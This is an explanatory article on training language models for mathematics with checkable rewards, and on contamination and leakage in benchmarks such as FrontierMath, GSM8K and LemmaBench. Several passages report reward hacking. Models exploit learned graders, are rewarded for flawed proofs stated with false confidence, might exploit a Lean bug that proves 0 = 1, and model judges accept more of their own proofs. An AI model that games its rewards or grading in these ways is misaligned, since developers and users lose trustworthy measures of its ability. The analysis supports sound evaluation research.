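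If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that a group of 16 attempts includes both correct and incorrect answers is 1 − *p*<sup>16</sup> − (1 − *p*)<sup>16</sup>. This is 81% at *p* = 10%, 15% at 1% or 99%, and 1.6% at 0.1%. The useful problems are those the model sometimes solves, and they change as it improves, so developers need a steady supply of harder ones. Problems that are far too hard waste nearly all the attempts.

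Human experts can't easily meet this demand. FrontierMath, with 60 authors and fees of up to $7,500, had only 350 problems. AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system behind most of the company's 2024 olympiad result, used about 80 million machine-translated problems and a program to choose among them. According to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the program gives priority to problems that are new or that AlphaProof has solved in only some recent attempts. The paper's supplement lists a weight of 1 for these problems, 0.1 for problems that remain unsolved after repeated attempts, and 0.001 for problems that AlphaProof has proved twelve times in a row.

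### Final answers as rewards

DeepSeek's run began with a base model, which had only learned to predict text. The company skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked solutions, because it suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit the model. The reward gave equal weight to getting the right answer and to separating the reasoning from the answer in the required format, but it did not assess the reasoning itself.

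The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem. Its solutions became longer, and it went back over its steps more often. The solutions were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, which the reward didn't penalise. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance.

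A false acceptance here is a right answer with a bad argument. Suppose three of eight attempts find the right number of regions, one with a proof and two by extending a pattern. Each of the three gets an advantage of +1.29, so extending the pattern gets twice as much reinforcement as the proof, and the model learns to extrapolate. Only problems where the pattern fails will discourage this, and the training set may contain few of them.

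*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that within a year, models trained on final answers reached close to perfect scores on the AIME and a similar competition. The models still often wrote invalid proofs, and they accepted some proofs with obvious flaws when asked to judge them.

### Lean as the source of rewards

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, one tactic at a time. After each tactic, Lean returns what remains to be proved. A network with three billion parameters then suggests the next tactics and estimates how many steps are left, while a search program explores the most promising routes. The score drops by one point for each tactic, which favours short proofs. AlphaProof discards the failed attempts and trains the network to reproduce the tactics from successful proofs, whereas GRPO compares attempts within a group.

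A language model produced the 80 million statements by translating about one million problems from ordinary language into Lean, with many versions of each. Experts checked its translations of 50 olympiad problems and found only 60% correct. That many errors would make a benchmark useless, but they do little harm in training. A mistranslated statement is still a definite claim that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and Lean checks the result as strictly as any other. AlphaProof therefore learns valid reasoning even when the problem differs from the original. If the mistake made the problem trivial, AlphaProof soon solves it every time and the program almost stops choosing it.

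Lean would accept a false proof only because of a bug. Such bugs are rare, but one could do more damage than any other kind of false acceptance. A model that found a way to prove 0 = 1 could use it to earn the reward on every problem, and training would make it do so more often. Hubert and colleagues guarded against this by rechecking every finished proof with the standard Lean program and confirming that it used only the three standard axioms.

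The reward from Lean doesn't depend on a proof's readability either. In several of the proofs published by Hubert and colleagues, AlphaProof names a variable "and".

### Learned graders as the source of rewards

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, and neither an answer key nor Lean can check such proofs. DeepSeekMath-V2 gets its rewards from a language model trained to grade them. The grader gives 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for a fatally flawed one. To train the grader, experts first scored a sample of model-written proofs of contest problems, and the grader received more reward the closer its scores were to theirs.

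This left a loophole, because the grader could give a flawed proof the right score while objecting to an error that wasn't there. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader to check the first one's objections. The average quality of the first grader's reports, as measured by the second, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

The model that writes the proofs must also assess and score them. Its reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. The self-assessment's score depends on how closely the model's score for the proof matches the grader's. The table gives the reward in five cases, assuming that the second grader finds no fault with the self-assessment.

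| Proof | Grader's score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flawed | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Flawed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flawed, but the grader misses it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flawed, but the grader misses it | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

When the grader correctly detects a flaw in a proof, the model receives some reward for admitting it. When the grader misses the flaw, the model receives the full reward for a bad proof and for claiming that it is correct, and would receive less if it admitted the flaw. Accepting a bad proof therefore reinforces both the faulty argument and the model's false confidence in it.

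Such errors are harder to catch because, in the last two rounds, the graders' repeated verdicts entirely replaced the experts' scores, although Shao and colleagues report that the verdicts and scores agreed well. The proof-writing model also starts each round as a copy of the grader, so the two may miss the same mistakes.

The final results suggest that this did not cause serious problems at competition level. Human experts gave the model's best proofs full credit on five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120 points, while the best human participant scored 90. But these proofs came from a long search that could generate and grade more than 8,000 candidates per problem, so they are weaker evidence of the quality of a single attempt.

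### Which errors matter most?

If a verifier's errors are random, they mostly slow training down. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones, and an attempt earns a reward of 1 if accepted and 0 if rejected. A correct attempt still earns 0.8 more than a wrong one on average, so training pushes the model toward correct answers.

Systematic errors are worse because a model can learn to exploit them. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns rewards in a way its developers did not intend. DeepSeek avoided learned graders when it trained R1-Zero because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. Ten months later, its researchers used one for proofs, with the second grader as a safeguard. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, adds that the risk also depends on the model, since a weak model may never produce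 an answer that exploits an error.

False rejections usually do less harm than false acceptances. If an answer key contains a wrong 25-digit number, no attempt is likely to match it, so every attempt gets zero reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. Outside mathematics, *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) studied agents rewarded by a model that interprets images and text, and found that false acceptances lowered their final scores more than false rejections did.

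### Does the training add ability?

A model that scores higher after training may have learned to solve new problems, or it may solve the same problems more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to find out which by giving models up to 1,024 attempts per problem. If reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) adds ability, the trained model should solve problems that its base model can't, even when the base model gets as many attempts as researchers can practically run.

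Researchers compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Most were Qwen2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models were clearly better on the first attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on all six mathematics tests. On the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

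In another experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, first attempt | New problems, first attempt | New problems, within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's first-attempt score but reduced the share of problems it could solve at all. Suppose a model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts but no longer uses the approach that works on B. Its average first-attempt score rises from 6% to 45%, but it solves only one of the problems within 256 attempts, instead of both.

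Yue and colleagues also found that the base model was already likely to produce the trained model's solutions. A third model, trained to imitate solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, outperformed its base model however many attempts each was given. Yue and colleagues conclude that models can learn new ways of reasoning from a stronger one, but that RLVR, as practised at the time, only made the ways they already had more frequent.

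#### Lucky answers

With so many attempts, some right answers will be guesses. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random picks would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the AIME problems that the models rarely solved. The base model produced at least one correct chain of reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model did so for four of six. They saw the same crossover in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by luck.

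They may have read the solutions generously. One of the two base-model solutions they print as correct is for a problem about how many of 900 residents own all four of certain things. The model's method was valid, but it wrote 1,924 − 805 instead of 2,024 − 905. Both numbers were 100 too small, so the errors cancelled and it still got the right answer, 73. One such case doesn't overturn the result, especially since the trained models may have had the same kind of luck.

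#### Longer and broader training

A more serious objection is that the narrowing may come partly from too much practice on too few problems. If each step used one batch of 128 problems, the run in the table went through its 2,000 problems about 29 times. Between steps 150 and 450, the score rose by 16 points on those problems but by only three on new ones, which is a sign of overfitting. After the shorter runs, models trained with three of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared solved slightly more of the new problems within 256 attempts than the base model did. The researchers leave open whether training on a larger scale could surpass the base model.

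DeepSeek's run went through its problems only 1.6 times and had 23 times as many steps. Hubert and colleagues trained AlphaProof on an even larger scale and did find a lasting gain. The final version solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with only 300 search steps, and earlier versions could not match that even with far more search. This is good evidence that training on verified solutions can add ability. However, besides being trained on a larger scale than the models Yue and colleagues tested, AlphaProof gets feedback from Lean after every tactic. Yue and colleagues suggest that a lack of such interaction may explain their result.

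*Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) also reports that three trained models with seven to nine billion parameters kept a clear lead over their base models. But it allowed at most 16 attempts per problem, and the base models in the study by Yue and colleagues often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because making a model more reliable on single steps can give it a new ability on long problems. If a proof takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it will complete the proof about once in 70,000 attempts. At 98% per step, it will succeed more than a third of the time. The model can then solve a problem it almost never solved before, without having learned any new kind of step. This effect is small for most of the problems in the study by Yue and colleagues, because their solutions are short.

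The 2026 results show that training as a whole has added a great deal of ability, but they don't show which part of training was responsible. GPT-6 Astra disproved one of Erdős's conjectures in six out of six attempts. To find out whether RLVR made this possible, researchers would have to give Astra's base model the same problem hundreds of times. Each attempt would cost up to $300, and outsiders do not have access to the base model.

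### Random rewards

A higher score may not come from the verified answers. The clearest sign of this is a June 2025 experiment called *Spurious Rewards*, in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's specialised mathematics model, with random rewards. A correct attempt was no more likely to earn a reward than a wrong one. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the model's score on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers.

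The effect was not general. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse, and even Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME. Researchers still disagree about the cause.

One explanation is clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. If an update can raise a probability by up to 20%, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, but a token at 90% would have a limit of 108%, which it can never reach. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping holds back the rises of rare tokens more than those of common ones, so the model's existing tendencies get stronger. Qwen tends to reason in the style of computer code, and its score rises if that style leads to more correct answers than its other approaches.

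Other researchers calculate that this effect is too small and have found gains from random rewards in other model families, especially strong ones. Contamination is a third possible explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are. Less variety helps if the model's most common approach is good, but it can also lock in a bad one.

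*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the prompt also matters. In its experiment, an OLMo-2 model trained on strings of random tokens in place of problems, with rewards decided by coin toss. In one version, an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string, and in the other the string stood alone. After 500 steps the two versions had very different accuracy, and Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. The paper proposes that the instruction brings out useful behaviour the model already has, and that some of the random updates happen to reinforce it.

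All of these explanations make it harder to interpret a higher score on an old benchmark. If someone trains a Qwen model with a new method and its MATH-500 score rises by 20 points, the method may have taught it nothing about mathematics. A control run with random rewards would show how much of the gain would have happened anyway.

### Practising for the test

FrontierMath's scoring rule is nearly the same as R1-Zero's reward, since both depend on the final answer and not on the reasoning. Besides mathematics, a model trained this way learns to present its answer in a form the grading program can read, which base models often fail to do, and to keep working towards a single result. It also learns to always submit something, because a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank.

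Scores may rise faster on benchmarks that resemble the training reward than on tasks without a verifier. Consistent with this, final-answer scores rose first, while the same models still failed at proofs. Proofs improved in 2025, when developers began to reward them too. But proofs may have improved later simply because they are harder.

There is similar evidence from skills that a checker for final answers or Lean proofs doesn't reward. More reasoning time did not help models notice the flawed questions in Soohak, and Astra's proofs in the third batch of First Proof were more often correct than properly cited.

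AlphaProof also trained for individual test problems. For the 2024 olympiad, it generated variants of each problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on them for two to three days before it found a proof. On a larger set of past olympiad problems, it solved 33% with two minutes of computing on one of Google's AI chips, and 58% when it could train on variants for the equivalent of 500 days on one chip. The higher score is legitimate because Lean checked every proof, but it includes the effect of training during the test.

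Researchers could measure the effect of practice directly by training two copies of one base model, rewarding one for final answers and the other for proofs, and then giving both copies both kinds of test. If each copy did better on the kind it had practised, the difference would indicate how much of a score comes from familiarity with the format.

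## Could the model have seen the problems or solutions before?

A model that saw a problem's solution during training may give the right answer without being able to solve similar problems. Developers train language models on a large part of the public internet and rarely publish the training data, so outsiders usually can't check whether it included a particular problem. Developers can also get access to problems that were never published.

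### How problems leak

The simplest way for a model to see the problems or solutions beforehand is for someone to publish them. GSM8K and MATH have been online with their solutions since 2021, and people have copied them into forums and other datasets. A developer can search its training data for the test problems and delete what it finds, but the search will miss translated or reworded copies.

It will also miss near-copies. If a textbook solves FrontierMath's polynomial problem for degree 17 instead of 19, a model that remembers the textbook only has to change the degree. FrontierMath allows solvers to use any published theorem, so this would not be cheating, but the right answer would be weak evidence that the model could have found the argument itself.

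A model with web search can read the textbook during the test instead of having to remember it. Epoch AI allows search on FrontierMath because the problems are unpublished, but that reason holds only as long as nobody posts a problem or its solution. Search also makes near-copies more useful, as with the 2011 preprint that GPT-5.4 Pro found.

Testing can leak problems. Anyone who tests a closed model has to send the problems to servers that the developer controls or has access to, and a company that stores these requests could collect the problems. The answer key stays with the tester, but the stored replies may include correct solutions. Problem writers who try out drafts on leading models, as FrontierMath's writers did in Berkeley, take the same risk before the benchmark exists.

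Epoch AI avoids sending problems to a model's developer where it can. For data security, it ran the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 on servers of the American company Fireworks instead of DeepSeek's own. Epoch AI first confirmed on public benchmarks that the model did equally well with both hosts, but the runs on Fireworks had a very high rate of technical errors. Epoch AI has no such choice with closed models. It tested Grok 4 through xAI's own service, and xAI paid for the evaluation, although Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and says it publishes all results regardless of how well a model does.

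Nobody outside the companies knows whether they search their records for test problems. In the comments on the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, one reader gave odds of at least two to one that OpenAI does not. He reasoned that discovery would embarrass the company, that employees might object or tell the press, and that internal privacy rules were an obstacle. His reasons are sensible, but his estimate is a guess about one company.

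### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

After a pilot funded by the investor Nat Friedman, OpenAI commissioned 300 FrontierMath problems, which it owns, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch AI may test any company's models on these problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else.

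When Epoch AI announced the benchmark on 7 November 2024, it did not mention OpenAI. Its agreement with OpenAI required it to get permission before disclosing OpenAI's role, and it had asked for that permission before the announcement. It received permission shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI presented o3 and its score of 25%. Epoch AI then thanked OpenAI for its support, but did not explain until January 2025 that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions.

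Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. They had signed confidentiality agreements and been told not to discuss the problems by email or work on them in online tools such as Overleaf. According to the LessWrong post, most of them probably believed that the questions and answers would stay entirely private. Some readers added that contributors who hoped to warn the world about dangerous AI advances might have refused to help a company make such advances.

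Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from naming its funder or revealing OpenAI's access, and that it should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI later acknowledged in a statement that the agreement had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, without naming the company. It had told only some of them.

#### The promise not to train

The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and several readers urged him to get this in writing. A FrontierMath contributor replied that a written promise would hardly reassure him either, because outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI kept it and people sometimes train on data by accident. Another reader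 thought a contract would still have some value because a company that broke it would face a greater legal risk if an employee came forward.

A developer that promises not to train on a benchmark can still tune to it by using the scores to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a company tests 20 equally good versions, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two percentage points. On average, the highest-scoring one will score almost four points too high, even though none of the problems entered the training data. Frequent testing can also help the company find out which training methods work, an advantage over competitors that don't have the problems.

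According to a later comment under the post, Nat McAleese of OpenAI denied this, writing that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". Another reader pointed out that this is plausible because OpenAI received the problems only a few months before it announced o3. Elliot Glazer, FrontierMath's lead mathematician, also believed that OpenAI had not trained on the problems, but said that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model itself. McAleese's denial covers only o1 and o3, and OpenAI has had the problems the whole time it was developing its later models.

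#### The held-out set

Epoch AI was still preparing a held-out set when Besiroglu's reply gave the impression that one already existed. No such set could therefore have confirmed o3's 25% score when OpenAI announced it. Epoch AI planned to give OpenAI the statements of 50 problems but not their solutions. This would only partly protect the test, because a company with the statements can have mathematicians solve the problems or can study how its models approach such questions.

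Epoch AI kept this arrangement for Tiers 1–3 and reports that OpenAI has the statements of all 290 private problems from version 1 and the solutions to 237 of them. Tier 4, which OpenAI also commissioned, is better protected. OpenAI has the statements and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch AI withholds both for the other 20. For its collection of open problems, Epoch AI no longer grants exclusive access and commits to offering the verifiers to all buyers on the same terms.

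### What the held-out problems show

If access helps OpenAI's models, they should do better on the Tier 4 problems OpenAI has than on the 20 of 48 that are held out from it. GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs. If both groups were equally hard and access made no difference, about 3.3 of the eight (8 × 20/48) should come from the held-out set. Five did, so there is no sign that access helped.

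GPT-5 Pro solved 11% of the problems OpenAI had and 25% of the held-out problems, but eight solutions are too few to rule out an advantage on OpenAI's set. The 14-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 36 points higher on the held-out set to 8 points higher on OpenAI's. An eight-point advantage would be large for a model that scored 12.5% in a single run.

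Epoch AI published the same comparison for two later models. The last column shows the probability that at least this many of the solved problems would be held out if the groups were equally hard and access made no difference.

| Model | Solved, OpenAI's 28 problems | Solved, 20 held-out problems | Held-out solutions expected | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs) | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) | 3.3 | 18% |
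| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) | 6.3 | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) | 7.5 | 3% |

Epoch AI concluded from GPT-5.2 Pro's result that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". That is correct, but such a large gap in favor of the held-out problems suggests that the two groups are not equally hard. The held-out problems may be easier, or fewer of them may have had faulty answer keys. The three rows are only weak confirmation of each other, because they cover related models and the same 48 problems.

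If the held-out problems are easier, they can hide an advantage from OpenAI's access to the other problems. For example, if GPT-5.2 Pro would have solved only two of OpenAI's 28 problems without access, then access more than doubled its successes on them, but the table would look the same. Epoch AI could test this with models from Google and Anthropic, which don't have the problems. If all the models do better on the held-out set by a similar margin, access probably doesn't matter. If the margin is much larger for Google's and Anthropic's models, OpenAI's models are doing suspiciously well on the problems the company has.

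On Tiers 1–3, by contrast, GPT-5.4 Pro scored higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has, solving 52% of those 237 problems and 42% of the other 53. The standard error of the difference is nearly eight points, and Epoch AI notes that the difference is not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a small disadvantage to an advantage of about 25 points. OpenAI has the statements of all the problems, so even with a much larger sample, this comparison would measure only the benefit of having the solutions.

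The scores rule out crude memorisation. A model that had learned all 237 answers, including any wrong ones in the answer key, would have scored at least 82% on Tiers 1–3. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50%. On Tier 4, such a model would have solved all 28 of OpenAI's problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved seven. Subtler effects, such as tuning or partial memory of a few solutions, remain possible.

Access to the problems is a less likely explanation for GPT-6 Astra's result on version 2. Epoch AI removed seven Tier 4 problems in the June 2026 revision. Even if all seven were held out, 13 held-out problems remain. Astra failed only one problem in the tier, so it solved at least 12 of those 13. Access to the other problems can't explain that if Epoch AI has kept the held-out ones private. Claude Fable 5's score of 88% on Tier 4 is further evidence, because Anthropic has no such access.

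One weakness in this argument is that Epoch AI had run earlier OpenAI models on the held-out problems, partly by typing them into the ChatGPT website, so the statements had been on OpenAI's servers several times before Astra appeared. There is no sign that OpenAI used them, but a held-out set becomes less useful for checking a company's models each time a tester sends that company the problems.

### Looking for traces in the model

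Researchers can also look for contamination without a held-out set, for example by writing a new test that closely matches an old one. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems that people wrote without help from language models. The problems match those in the older test, GSM8K, in number of steps, size of answers and difficulty for human solvers. A model that has really learned this kind of arithmetic should do equally well on both tests.

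Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, according to the paper's revised version (the first version reported gaps of up to 13). The leading models of the time showed little or no gap. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's problems word for word also tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that memorisation was one cause. But the correlation was moderate, and heavy training on problems in the same style can also produce a gap.

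Comparing a model's scores on old and new problems works much less well for research mathematics. With over a thousand problems in each test, the standard error of the gap between the scores is about two points for a model that gets 60% right. With 41 problems in each, as in Tier 4, it would be 11 points for a model that solves half of them, so only a gap of more than 20 points could be distinguished from chance. Mathematicians would also have to write 41 new problems of the same difficulty, without human scores on the old ones to help them match it.

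A more direct method is to show a model the beginning of a test problem and see whether it can write the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500. It completed 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen also correctly answered more than half of the truncated problems, although the missing part usually contained information needed to solve them. It completed none of the problems word for word in a test that appeared after Qwen2.5's release.

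A model can sometimes guess how a short, conventional problem ends, so the comparisons with Llama and the newer test are essential. They make the result hard to explain unless Qwen's training data contained MATH-500 problems. Many researchers therefore now distrust gains on MATH-500 as evidence that a new training method works, especially since random rewards also raised Qwen's score.

A failed completion is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because the model may have seen only a translation or the solution, or it may remember the answer but not the wording. Developers can also train models not to recite text. Outsiders can't use the method on FrontierMath, because only 12 of its problems are public. Epoch AI could, but it would have to send the beginnings of secret problems to the developers.

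MathArena tests models on new competitions soon after they take place, and compares results on competitions held before and after a model's training. Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, found that most models did roughly 10–20% better on the 2024 AIME than their results on newer competitions would predict, after adjusting for how well human contestants did. The 2024 problems had been online long enough to enter the training data.

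The adjustment assumes that exams harder for people are also harder for models, which need not be true. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a single model's score has a standard error of up to nine points. The pattern across many models is therefore more convincing than any one model's gap. Even testing a model on the day of the exam does not completely rule out contamination, because a new exam can contain old ideas. The MathArena team found problems online that closely resemble several from the 2025 AIME.

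FrontierMath's faulty answer keys could also be used to test for contamination. A model that matches a wrong 25-digit answer has probably either made the author's mistake or seen the key. Epoch AI has stored answers from many models. If OpenAI's models matched the wrong keys more often on problems whose solutions OpenAI had, and other companies' models showed no such difference, this would be strong evidence of contamination. If OpenAI's models matched hardly any of the wrong keys, it would be evidence against memorised answers, though not against tuning.

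### Secrecy

FrontierMath relies mainly on secrecy to prevent leakage, but secrecy also excludes people who could find mistakes. The 2026 review that corrected or removed 42% of the problems began after OpenAI reported unexpected errors. OpenAI was the only outside company with the solutions, so it could compare them with its models' work. A competitor whose model kept missing a problem could not tell whether the model or the answer key was wrong.

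Publishing the problems would not have solved this by itself, since the meaningless formula in the first public example went unreported for months. But a mathematician who doubts a published problem can work it out, and readers can judge its difficulty. With secret problems, both have to rely on the test maker and the few examples it releases.

The case for keeping the problems secret weakens once models solve nearly all of them. Publishing Tier 4 would now do little harm to comparisons between the best models, and it would let mathematicians see what kind of problems Astra solved to score 97.6%. However, under the agreement Epoch AI described in 2025, Epoch can't share OpenAI's problems without the company's written permission.

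### New problems every week

A test maker who replaces the problems often enough doesn't need to keep them secret. *LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) takes its problems from new research papers on the preprint server arXiv, using lemmas, the smaller results that mathematicians prove on the way to a theorem. Anyone can later train a model on an old batch without spoiling the next one.

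A lemma rarely makes sense outside its paper, so a language model searches the preceding pages for the missing definitions. One extracted lemma reads, "If *F* is reciprocal, then *G* and *H* are even." Here, reciprocal means that *F*(*x*) = *F*(1/*x*) for every positive *x*, while *G*(*t*) is *F*(*e*<sup>*t*</sup>) and *H*(*t*) is *G*(*t*) + 1. With these definitions, the lemma is easy to prove. Replacing *t* by −*t* turns *e*<sup>*t*</sup> into 1/*e*<sup>*t*</sup>, which leaves the value of *F* unchanged, so *G* and *H* don't change either.

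A model then judges whether each lemma is complete. When GPT-5 both extracted and judged lemmas from full papers, mathematicians agreed that 90% of those it accepted were complete. Each model under test writes a proof, and another copy of that model or a rival model grades it. This lets LemmaBench include results without numerical answers. MathArena's ArxivMath, a similar project from 2026, uses only questions with checkable answers. According to Peyronnet and colleagues, it gets about 40 problems from two months of papers, while LemmaBench gets about 400 lemmas from two weeks.

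| Papers from | Complete lemmas | Best model | Proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last week of August 2025 | about 240 | GPT-5 | 12.3% |
| First week of February 2026 | 358 | GPT-5 | 29.6% |
| Last week of April 2026 | 120 | GPT-5.5 | 40.8% |

The score more than doubled between the first two batches, even though GPT-5 was both the best model and the judge each time. Unless OpenAI had changed the model substantially in the meantime, much of the increase must come from the lemmas or the method. The February lemmas, for instance, went through additional filters and may have been easier. Peyronnet and colleagues see very fast progress in these figures, but the rise to 40.8% could also be partly due to changes in the lemmas or the method.

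The score also depends heavily on the judge. On the April batch, GPT-5.5 accepted 40.8% of its own proofs and only 30.8% of Gemini 3.1's. Gemini 3.1 accepted 65.8% of GPT-5.5's proofs and 69.2% of its own, its highest rate. Each model therefore accepted more of its own proofs than of the other's. In an alternative test on the February lemmas, GPT-5 scored only 15% when the judge had to approve every step.

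Mathematicians reviewed 44 proofs from the first batch and upheld 67% to 83% of those the judges had accepted, depending on the model. Peyronnet and colleagues expect later judges to be at least as reliable, but they had no human reviews of the newer batches. LemmaBench avoids most of the risk of leaked solutions, but it relies on judges that make more mistakes than a program with a good answer key.

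Some leakage remains possible. The pipeline takes the most recent version of each paper, regardless of when the first version appeared, so a lemma in a "new" paper may have been online for months. Other lemmas may restate known results. Since February, Peyronnet and colleagues have discarded lemmas that cite a source, but an author may not know that someone else proved the same lemma years ago. Web search would defeat the test, because the model could look up the paper that contains the proof.

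### Using a problem only once

First Proof uses each problem in only one test, before the mathematicians publish their solutions. This protects strongly against leaked proofs, though in their own trials the organisers send the problem statements to some developers in advance. However, later models can't take the same test under the same conditions. If a new system solves nine of ten problems and an older one solved six of a different ten, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the problems.

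Test makers could measure this by running the same older model on every new batch. Its training ended before the problems appeared, so any change in its score would reflect the difficulty of the batch. If Peyronnet and colleagues had also tested GPT-5 on the April lemmas, they could have separated GPT-5.5's progress from a change in the lemmas' difficulty. The older model must remain available, which outsiders can be sure of only if its weights are public.

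## How far does a high score carry over to other work?

A model can overfit to a benchmark without having seen any of its problems, because practice on similar ones is enough. Suppose a developer trains a model on a million counting problems about tilings, paths and necklaces. None of them appears in the test, but half of the test is made up of such problems. The model's score will rise much more than its ability in the rest of mathematics. This can happen even if the developer has no particular test in mind, because developers and benchmark authors both use problems with checkable answers.

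Choosing between model versions or harness settings by their benchmark scores has a similar effect. A developer may try dozens of prompts or different numbers of checks and keep the combination that scores highest, which may only have been lucky.

### Picking the best of many equal models

A simple simulation shows how much luck can add. Every version of the model has a 50% chance of solving any problem, so each attempt is a coin toss. The developer tests all the versions and reports only the best score. On average, that score will be:

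| Versions tested | Best score on 50 problems | Best score on 500 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 58% | 53% |
| 20 | 63% | 54% |
| 100 | 68% | 56% |

The winner will still average 50% on new problems.

Real versions differ in ability, so part of the highest-scoring version's lead usually reflects greater ability. If the versions' true success rates have a standard deviation of three percentage points, the highest scorer of 20 versions on a 50-problem test will score about 14 points above the average version, but only about two of those points will remain on new problems. With 500 problems, the lead will be about seven points, and more than four will remain.

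Tier 4 of FrontierMath has only 41 private problems, so choosing the version of a system that scores best on them could raise the score a great deal through luck. A company can only select on problems it has, so this luck disappears when someone else tests the chosen version on other problems. Epoch AI's test of the AI co-mathematician had this protection because the developers never saw the problems, though they could still have tuned the system to problems of the same general kind. According to *AI co-mathematician*, the system solved three problems that no earlier system had solved and failed on two that others had.

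### Changing the numbers, wording or conditions

Near transfer means using a skill on tasks that closely resemble the practised ones, and far transfer means using it on very different tasks. Researchers often test near transfer by making small changes to known problems.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 school math problems from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. For 21 of the 25 models tested, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the range of scores on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

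They also made problems longer. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. In a longer version, the rate drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, and the call costs $24. A third version adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which lowers the cost to $18. Scores fell with each added condition, but a longer problem also gives any solver more chances to make a mistake.

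Accuracy fell most when problems included irrelevant details. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini had the largest drop in accuracy, more than 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

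#### Objections to the kiwi problems

Some of the evidence for this conclusion was weaker than it looked. Mirzadeh and colleagues stressed that a model's best and worst scores on the 50 sets of problems could be 12 or 15 points apart. But each set had only 100 problems, so the score of a model that solves 80% of them has a standard error of four points. If all the problems were equally hard for the model, chance alone would put the best and worst of 50 scores about 18 points apart. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* uses the study as an example of why AI evaluations need basic statistical tests.

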